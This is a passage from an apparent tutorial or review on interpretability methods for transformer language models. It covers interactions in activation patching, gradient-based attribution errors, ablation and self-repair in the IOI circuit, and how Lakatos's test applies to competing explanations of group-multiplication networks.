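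Most circuit claims rest on patches of one component at a time. If a patch shows that a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference, people tend to assume that it would still add 0.5 after some earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this directly. They measured the output with both heads unchanged, with each changed while they held the other fixed, and with both changed, and calculated

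$$T = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{A} - Y_{B} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

If the two effects are additive, $T$ is zero. They are not additive in the "and" and "or" circuits, where the output is 1 when the behaviour is intact and 0 when it is broken.

| Circuit | Neither changed | A changed | B changed | Both changed | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A **and** B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
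| A **or** B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Kadu and colleagues first worked out how much single patches can miss in an idealised case, where the earlier head's output affects the later one's linearly. A cubic formula for how two heads affect the output has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five heads, single patches can determine only 16 out of 56, which leaves 71% untested.

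Kadu and colleagues then re-analysed 185 runs they had already inspected, on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, joint patches would have made the interaction they had predicted from the connection between two sites more than ten times as visible as single patches would. This measures how easily a researcher could detect such an interaction, and doesn't show that the models have one.

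The direct test paired the four S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit with the three name movers. Changing the S-Inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Some individual states deviated more, and the largest deviation in a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered replication with 24 new prompts, the deviations stayed within both size limits for all eight templates.

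The replication was also meant to compare these pairs with control heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the controls' deviations were too close to numerical noise to measure, so the comparison was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues call the whole result exploratory because the preregistered rule required every criterion to pass.

The result is also narrow, because the researchers fixed the name mover's output by hand, which blocks the main route by which S-Inhibition heads influence name movers. It suggests that the two outputs combine almost additively once the heads have written them. When the name movers are free to respond, changing the S-Inhibition heads clearly alters what the name movers write, so this result doesn't justify adding up the effects of ordinary single patches.

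### Gradient estimates

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads that is easy, but for every neuron in a large model it isn't. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the metric $M$ changes as an activation changes. For an activation $a$ that the patch would change by $\delta$,

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

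Ordinary attribution patching uses only the first term. The second term corrects for curvature using $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. If $M = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, the true change is 3. The first term gives 2, and the second adds the missing 1.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters and traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The error was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the patched component itself, so earlier fixes based on that curvature missed its main source.

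The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error after splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
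| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of these models. On factual recall, the error is still large after five steps, and in Pythia-410M a single correction made the error much worse because the patch was too large for the approximation to hold.

Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. Correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

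Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In the $a^2$ example it is 0.5. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged had estimates that were badly wrong. The score is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check, but a high score alone is a poor reason to discard one.

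They leave changes to several tokens at once and tests on larger models to future work. They also measure accuracy against exact patching of one component at a time, so even a perfect correction would miss interactions between heads. After a failed prediction, the list of suspected components is usually short enough to patch exactly. Gradients are most useful for drawing up that list in a large model.

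### What to try next

| Result | Likely explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noising breaks the behaviour, but denoising doesn't restore it | The component needs a partner | Denoise it together with other candidates |
| Denoising restores the behaviour, but noising does nothing | Another component can do the same job | Noise the candidates together |
| Both have a large effect | The signal passes through here | Patch paths to find what writes to it and what reads from it |
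| Neither has any effect | The model doesn't use the information here, or the pair doesn't change it | Patch the whole residual stream at the same layer and token |
| The residual stream has a large effect, but no single component does | Several components share the work | Patch them in groups, then measure $T$ for pairs |
| One direction has a larger effect than the whole activation | The training objective inflated it, or two signals cancel | Retrain the direction to match the whole activation's effect, and look for it in the residual stream |
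| The gradient estimate and the exact patch disagree | The network responds nonlinearly | Use the exact result, and recheck other components with a high warning score |

When patching a component has no effect in either direction, the researcher can patch the residual stream at the same layer and token as a positive control. If that changes the output, the prompt pair is suitable and the researcher can try other components there. If it doesn't, the information may be at another token or matter at another layer, and patching each layer and token in turn will usually find it. If only replacing the whole layer changes the answer, the information is probably spread across several tokens, and the researcher should patch those together.

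## When to ablate

Ablation is a good next experiment when rival explanations differ on whether the behaviour depends on a component, or when a researcher suspects that a circuit is missing something. Unlike patching, it doesn't require a counterfactual pair. But a small drop in performance after an ablation is easy to mistake for evidence that the component doesn't matter, because later parts of the network can compensate for the loss.

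### Removing a component, or everything else

Ablating one component of an otherwise intact model tests whether the behaviour depends on that component, while the faithfulness test ablates everything outside a circuit. A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and still omit components that the model uses.

A less complete circuit can match the full model's logit difference more closely than a more complete one. Wang and colleagues found this with a reduced version of the IOI circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers and three of the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they ablated everything outside the reduced circuit, the logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. With the full 26-head circuit, it was off by 0.46.

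Combining the two kinds of ablation exposes the omission. The researcher picks a set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$, removes it from both the circuit and the full model $M$, and compares the average logit differences $F$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $K$ is the three name movers, the cut-down circuit has no heads left to write the answer, while the full model still has its backup heads, so the gap is large. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst possible $K$, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets they found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the published circuit probably leaves something out too.

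### Behind the 5% drop

When removing the name movers did so little damage, Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the ablated model to see which heads were now writing the answer. They labeled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup" heads. These heads had no common role in the intact model. Four resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject. The label therefore describes only what they do after the ablation.

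*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads took over. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, and raised the backup heads' direct contribution by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. Direct contributions add up to the logit difference, apart from a rescaling step, so the name movers must have been contributing roughly 0.28 + 1.11, or about 1.4, and more if other heads also compensated. Judging the name movers by the ablation alone would have underestimated their contribution about fivefold.

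### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a formula. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's score, with everything later held fixed. An ablation measures the total effect, which includes how later components respond. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

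$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the score directly, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1.0. Then self-repair is −1.0 − (−3.0) = 2.0, so the rest of the network has compensated for two thirds of the head's direct contribution.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain self-repair in general, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the top answer's score, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At the middle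 layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, the network might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Some heads had sizeable direct effects that weren't clearly related to the drop after ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a standard factor.

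Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the network converts it to logits. An important head usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head shortens the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

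*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in its experiments. The two results are compatible because those experiments replaced a neuron's value with its value on an opposite input, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way deleting a head does.

### From negative heads to copy suppression

Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 looked strange on the IOI task because they lowered the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid large errors. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) found a better explanation for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text.

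Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. On IOI sentences, the name movers copy "Mary" from earlier in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" even though it is the right answer.

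To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average:

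$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{divergence with the head's direct effect ablated}}$$

The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most. The measure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but that path accounted for most of the head's influence on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

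Copy suppression also accounted for 39% of the self-repair on IOI. When a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

A negative head can also help on IOI. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found one in GPT-2 medium that attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's score. It contributed more to the logit difference than any other head in the model.

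### Locating the repair

A researcher can find which later components repair the damage by ablating the head again while freezing those components, which means holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. If freezing a component makes the drop larger, that component was doing some of the repair.

If the right answer's score starts at 15.0, ablating the earlier head with a direct effect of 3.0 lowers it to 12.0. A backup head then adds 0.8, and a negative head suppresses the answer by 0.6 less, which brings the score to 13.4. The shorter residual stream raises the score by another 4.5%, to 14.0, so the observed drop is 1.0.

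| Frozen while the head is ablated | Drop in score | Repair prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative head | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Rescaling | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| All three | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The shares add up to 2.0 here because the backup head and the negative head don't affect each other, though in a real network they often do. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact network. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that those heads had added. Perhaps other components responded to the freezing. Negative head 11.10, for example, has less to suppress when the backup heads write less.

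Freezing also suits the "Mary Park" puzzle. Ablating the backup heads, as planned, would also remove whatever they contribute to an ordinary sentence. The researcher could instead run the "Mary Park" sentence with the backup and negative heads frozen at their "Cedar Park" outputs. If the "compensated" explanation is right, the drop should be much larger than 0.23.

Gong and colleagues' method can suggest which heads to freeze when the researcher doesn't know. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. A documented backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The ranking was much less reliable outside this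 setting. Its agreement with directly measured repair averaged 0.12 across 12 tests on four groups of heads, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researcher still needs to freeze the suggested heads to confirm that they matter.

### Does anything switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the response of a "backup" component is already present in the intact model, rather than switching on when something breaks. The paper tests this by gradually changing the signal in a few important neurons from its normal strength through zero to its opposite. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range.

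Most of those experiments used true-or-false questions in four larger models. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven contributed more to the right answer as the main signal weakened. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that all self-repair is just the release of an opposing force, because a head that already helped a little and then helped more would also produce such a line. The backup heads as a group fit that description, going from 0.57 to 1.68.

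Components often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. But GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain the IOI result.

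### States the model never meets

Ablation can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to respond sensibly to such states, so some self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of the intervention.

Setting a component to zero is often not a neutral intervention. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 5, so zero is five times as far from it as the real "false" value, in the same direction. Zeroing the neuron therefore sends a greatly exaggerated "false" signal, which is wrong for the true statement and correct for the false one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes the general point that an ablation's strength depends on the data and differs from one pair of inputs to the next.

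Mean ablation removes the information specific to an input, but it too may produce an activation that the network can't process sensibly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares mean ablation to averaging the word representations for "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce the representation for "mediocre".

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions can easily push activations outside their natural range. Suppose all the natural activations for a class lie within a distance of 1 from a centre at (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the natural range, even though both original points were within it. The researchers also tested three common methods on trained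 models, including a version of DAS, and all three moved activations outside the natural distribution.

An intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computations. The danger is that it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive in normal runs, like the dormant number in the two-dimensional patching example. In one of Grant and colleagues' toy networks, an intervention changes the output to the class the researcher predicted by activating a unit that no natural member of that class activates. The result appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, but it doesn't show how the network normally reaches that answer. Freezing later components carries some of the same risk because it combines values from two different runs.

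### Better replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one or put the network into an incoherent state. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that changes the model's predictions least.

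Zero, mean and optimal ablation all remove the same information about the input, so any extra damage from the first two must come from spoofing. For the typical head or MLP block on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from inserting the zero rather than from losing information.

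Optimal ablation doesn't remove self-repair, because later components can still respond. It may even select values that trigger more repair, since repair would also keep the predictions close to the originals. To find out how much a component normally contributes, a researcher should therefore measure its direct effect or freeze the later components while ablating it.

For learned interventions such as DAS, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural range without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They caution that the penalty doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones.

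For everyday use, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing LayerNorm during the ablation, or patching single paths instead of whole components. The first two take little extra work.

### Why ablate at all?

Despite these problems, ablation is often good enough for finding a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that whether a component belongs in the circuit matters more than the exact size of its effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Components near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified. The argument also fails on narrow tasks such as IOI, where the repair can be almost complete.

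A ranking by direct effect can also miss components that work through others, such as the S-Inhibition heads, even though ablating those heads nearly eliminates the circuit's logit difference. And a researcher who wants to know whether deleting a component would stop a model from doing something needs the total effect, because it includes any self-repair.

### Reading the result

**No drop** in performance after an ablation means the model can manage without the component, though it may still use it. The next step is to calculate the component's direct effect. If that effect is large, freezing later components can show which of them compensate for the loss. If it is small, ablating the component together with others that might do the same job can test whether they are backups. Another check is whether the replacement value removed the right information. For example, an average over ordinary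 IOI sentences would preserve the fact that one name repeats.

**A full drop**, at least as large as the direct effect, suggests that the behaviour depends on the component, unless the ablation broke the model. Ablating a random component of similar size and testing the model on unrelated text can help distinguish these cases. If the drop is much larger than the direct effect, later components probably depend on this one, and path patching can identify them.

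**An improvement** usually means that the component was working against the right answer on this task. When Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a question about the colours of objects, replacing the inhibition heads' activations improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. These heads were suppressing all the colours in the question, including the right one. Adjusting four heads to act more as they do on IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Because rescaling alone can raise the score, the researcher should first repeat the ablation with LayerNorm frozen. A good follow-up is to study the component on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did with head 10.7.

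**A drop on only some inputs** may show what the component is for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. Ablating the directions that track the number of characters in the current line had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and the researchers compared this with ablating random directions. Replacing the activation with the average for a different character count changed where the model broke the line. If the affected inputs have no obvious feature in common, sorting them by the size of the drop, as with the "Mary Park" pairs, may suggest one to test on new inputs.

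## Whether to amend, narrow, replace or leave the claim

After the experiments, the researcher has to decide what to do with the original claim. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, list seven ways people respond to a result that contradicts their theory, and think the list is nearly complete.

| Response | Accepts the result? | Explains it? | Changes the theory? | Example from the history of science |
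|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | The fact that hot water can freeze faster than cold vanished from the scientific literature after the development of thermodynamics |
| Reject | No | Says why it is invalid | No | Millikan and Ehrenhaft each dismissed the other's data on the electron's charge |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Most nineteenth-century theorists treated Brownian motion as a problem for some other field |
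| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Ampère left one of his own experiments unexplained for over two years |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Critics of the meteor theory of extinction said that the iridium had seeped down from limestone |
| Change the periphery | Yes | Yes | Only the outer parts | An opponent of Galileo saw mountains on the moon and enclosed them in a transparent crystal sphere |
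| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes, the core | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

Most of these have counterparts in interpretability. Bayat Makou and colleagues rejected the apparent extra circuits for rare words as mostly noise. Nainani and colleagues reinterpreted the IOI circuit's high score on DoubleIO as an effect of the ablation, and made a peripheral change by adding edges. Nobody knows why the Pythia models settle on rare words later than on common ones, so that result is in abeyance. Narrowing a claim to the inputs where it works is a kind of exclusion. A claim can also be broadened, as when McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 suppresses copying in general.

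Any of these responses can be right except ignoring the result. The crystal sphere shows how good a bad response can look. It explains the observation and keeps the moon perfectly round, but no telescope could have detected the sphere.

### Anomalies that can wait

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that every theory fails to fit some results, and that scientists are usually right to treat these as puzzles to solve within the theory. For about sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory seemed to predict only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics, not in Newton's theory.

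Kuhn had no general rule for when an anomaly deserves more attention, but he thought it often does when it contradicts something fundamental in the theory or gets in the way of a practical use.

The historical evidence on what successful scientists do is mixed. According to Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, one line of research found that some famous scientists made important discoveries by following up surprising results, while another found that Michael Faraday did well by seeking confirmation early and disconfirmation late.

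Researchers have much less reason to be patient with circuit claims than with Newton's theory. Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps explain many different things, and they expected people to defend such beliefs more. Newton's theory met both conditions. The IOI circuit has plenty of evidence behind it but explains only how the model handles one kind of sentence, so setting aside its failures risks less but is also less justified.

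### Does the amendment predict anything?

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for amendments. He accepted that scientists can always protect the core of a theory by changing something less central. He called such a change **progressive** if it also predicts something new and observation confirms the prediction, and **degenerating** if it only accounts for the failure.

Nineteenth-century astronomy has an example of each. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

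One objection is that these verdicts come only in hindsight, since both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, added that the test sets no limit on how long a scientist may wait for a struggling theory to recover. Lakatos largely conceded this. He said he was appraising theories, not telling scientists what to do next, and that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating theory as long as its supporters admit its record. But journals and funders may reasonably turn those supporters down.

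That reply is fair, but it doesn't much help a researcher decide what to work on next week. It does suggest keeping a record that somebody could judge later. Before testing an amended circuit, the researcher can write down one result that the old version doesn't imply. Zhang and colleagues' additions to the IOI circuit captured something real, because the extended circuit also reproduced three quarters of the model's mistakes on new sentences. Without that evidence, the additions might look like a degenerating change, since 63 extra combinations of head and position could fit almost any result.

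### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have twice revised explanations of one small kind of network, and the second revision came with an unusually strict test. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, including the one that leaves every object in place. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, $x$ and $y$, and has to name the one that has the same effect as $y$ followed by $x$.

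The network has a single hidden layer, so its whole computation fits on one line. The score for each candidate answer $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Each neuron $i$ has one number for every possible $x$ and another for every possible $y$. It adds the two, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The network then multiplies the result by a weight for each candidate. The term $c(z)$ is a constant.

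Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained this with matrices in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Each shuffle can be written as a 5×5 matrix, with a 1 to show where each object goes and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. A set of matrices that behaves this way is called a representation, and the shuffles have several, of different sizes. In this account, the network multiplies the matrices for $x$ and $y$ and compares the product with each candidate $z$. In the 5×5 version, the comparison amounts to doing $y$ and $x$, undoing $z$, and counting the objects that are back where they started. The right answer returns all five, and a wrong one returns at most three.

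Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with evidence from the network's weights and from ablations. They found that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but that each network learned an arbitrary set of representations in an arbitrary order.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and proposed an account that sounds quite different, in which each neuron typically tests one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5. The 24 of the 120 shuffles that do this form a set called a coset. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined shuffle is in the coset. If they don't cancel, the neuron can raise the scores of the 96 shuffles outside it, and enough of these tests together leave only one answer.

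Both accounts have gaps. The matrix account doesn't explain how neurons that can only add two numbers and apply ReLU can multiply matrices. The coset account allows many different weights, including some that would make a network do the task badly.

### What both had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, re-examined the weights to see how the neurons fit together. Their main example is a circuit that reduces to five numbers, $a_1$ to $a_5$, one for each place. It has at least one neuron for each combination of starting and final place, so at least 25 neurons.

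The neuron for "object 1 ends up in place 2", for example, compares the place where $y$ puts object 1 with the place from which $x$ takes the object it puts in place 2. If the places are the same, $y$ followed by $x$ moves object 1 to place 2, and the neuron's two numbers cancel. If the places differ, the neuron outputs the difference between their numbers, or zero if the difference is negative. The network uses this output to lower the score of every candidate that moves object 1 to place 2.

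Suppose the five numbers are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and $y$ moves object 1 to place 3, whose number is 0. The table shows, for one choice of $x$, what happens to candidates depending on where they put object 1.

| Candidate puts object 1 in | $x$ fills that place from | Difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | Place 2 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Place 2 | Place 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Place 3 | Place 5 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
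| Place 4 | Place 1 | −2 − 0 = −2 | 0 |
| Place 5 (right) | Place 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Candidates that put object 1 in place 1 or 4 are wrong but get no penalty for that object. They can't avoid a penalty on all five objects, though. Any candidate's five differences add up to zero, because each place's number is added once and subtracted once. So if one difference is negative, another must be positive, which brings a penalty. As long as the five numbers are all different, only the right answer has a difference of zero for every object, so it always gets the highest score.

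This explains how the network works without multiplying any matrices. It also explains what both earlier groups saw. Each neuron's inputs depend only on where one object goes or comes from, which is the coset pattern. Each neuron's weights are also combinations of the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have their proposed structure if and only if the weights have both of these older properties. The older accounts did not describe how the neurons are related: they all use the same list of numbers, and together they cover every combination of places.

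Trained networks usually contain several such circuits, and most of the others replace the five numbered places with a larger set of points. In the geometry of the weights, the five places are evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and every shuffle rearranges these points among themselves. For shuffles of four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

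A more satisfying story isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each to prove something about the network. The method, called a compact proof, works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
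4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the lead is larger than that difference.

If the right answer leads by 8 in the idealised network, and errors could shrink the lead by at most 5, the real network must also get that pair right. If errors could shrink it by 10, the real network might get the pair wrong. The share of pairs whose lead is larger than the most that errors could shrink it is therefore a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, but it may then be too low to be useful.

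Running all 14,400 pairs gives the accuracy without any explanation. An explanation has to be faster than that. The new account is faster because its idealised network has the same lead on every pair, so step 2 needs only one run.

The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starting points.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
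| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
| New account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | Not given |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found two common faults. In some networks, the list of numbers varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some combinations of places had no neuron. These networks still do the task well, though nobody fully understands how.

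The 91.7% slightly overstates the account's success, because the researchers decided what counts as a bad fit by looking at networks with bad bounds. The 50.4% is a better summary of how much the account explains. But the failures are also the best argument for the method. All 100 networks had both of the older properties, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that they understood every network.

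The 0% bound for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Wu and colleagues say that a poor bound doesn't count strongly against an explanation, because the translation from an informal account to a proof may have used assumptions that were too pessimistic. To avoid penalizing the coset account for leaving out the constant $c(z)$, which is large in practice, they trained separate networks without that constant, and the bound was still 0%.

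The guarantee has other limits. The 0.75 seconds covers checking the explanation but not finding it. Finding it involved an unreliable clustering step, which the researchers ran several times per network, keeping the best result. They got no meaningful bound on the network's loss, which also reflects the network's confidence in its answers. The method is also a long way from applying to language models. The related proofs they cite concern finding the largest of four numbers and modular addition.

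### Interventions that would have worked anyway

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions and got the results they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no cosets of the kind the account needs, so the account can't be true of those networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
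|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for $x$ only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions had the same effects in both cases, so they are weak evidence for the coset account, though they could have shown it to be wrong. Some of the results are also unsurprising, because the network learns separate numbers for its two inputs, and swapping them would break almost any algorithm.

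In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) see this as a general problem. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis falsely identified brain regions that responded to the people's emotions because it didn't correct for the large number of regions tested. They note that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The clock networks are a good example of how to do this. Before accepting an intervention's result as support, researchers can run the same intervention on a model where the explanation must be false.

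### Applying Lakatos's test

The new account also explains a result that was puzzling under the old one. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. In the new account, the number of dimensions matters less than the number of points that the shuffles rearrange, because the circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points.

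| Representation | Dimensions | Fewest points | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

These are listed by how often networks learned them, from most to least. If size explained this order, the sign-standard representation should have ranked above the first five-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues trained networks with 128 hidden neurons, enough for five complete standard circuits but only one sign-standard circuit.

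By Lakatos's original standard this might not count, since the frequencies were already public. But his colleague Elie Zahar later argued that a known fact can support a theory if nobody built the theory to explain it, and Lakatos agreed. The steps Wu and colleagues took to find their circuit don't use the frequencies, so the account passes the revised test. It did less well on a new group, the 60 shuffles of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The researchers got some useful bounds for this group, but 78% of the networks didn't fit the account, compared with 45% for all 120 shuffles.

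The right response was to keep the older descriptions of individual neurons, which had held up, replace the algorithm, and make the new claim narrower than the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they examined.

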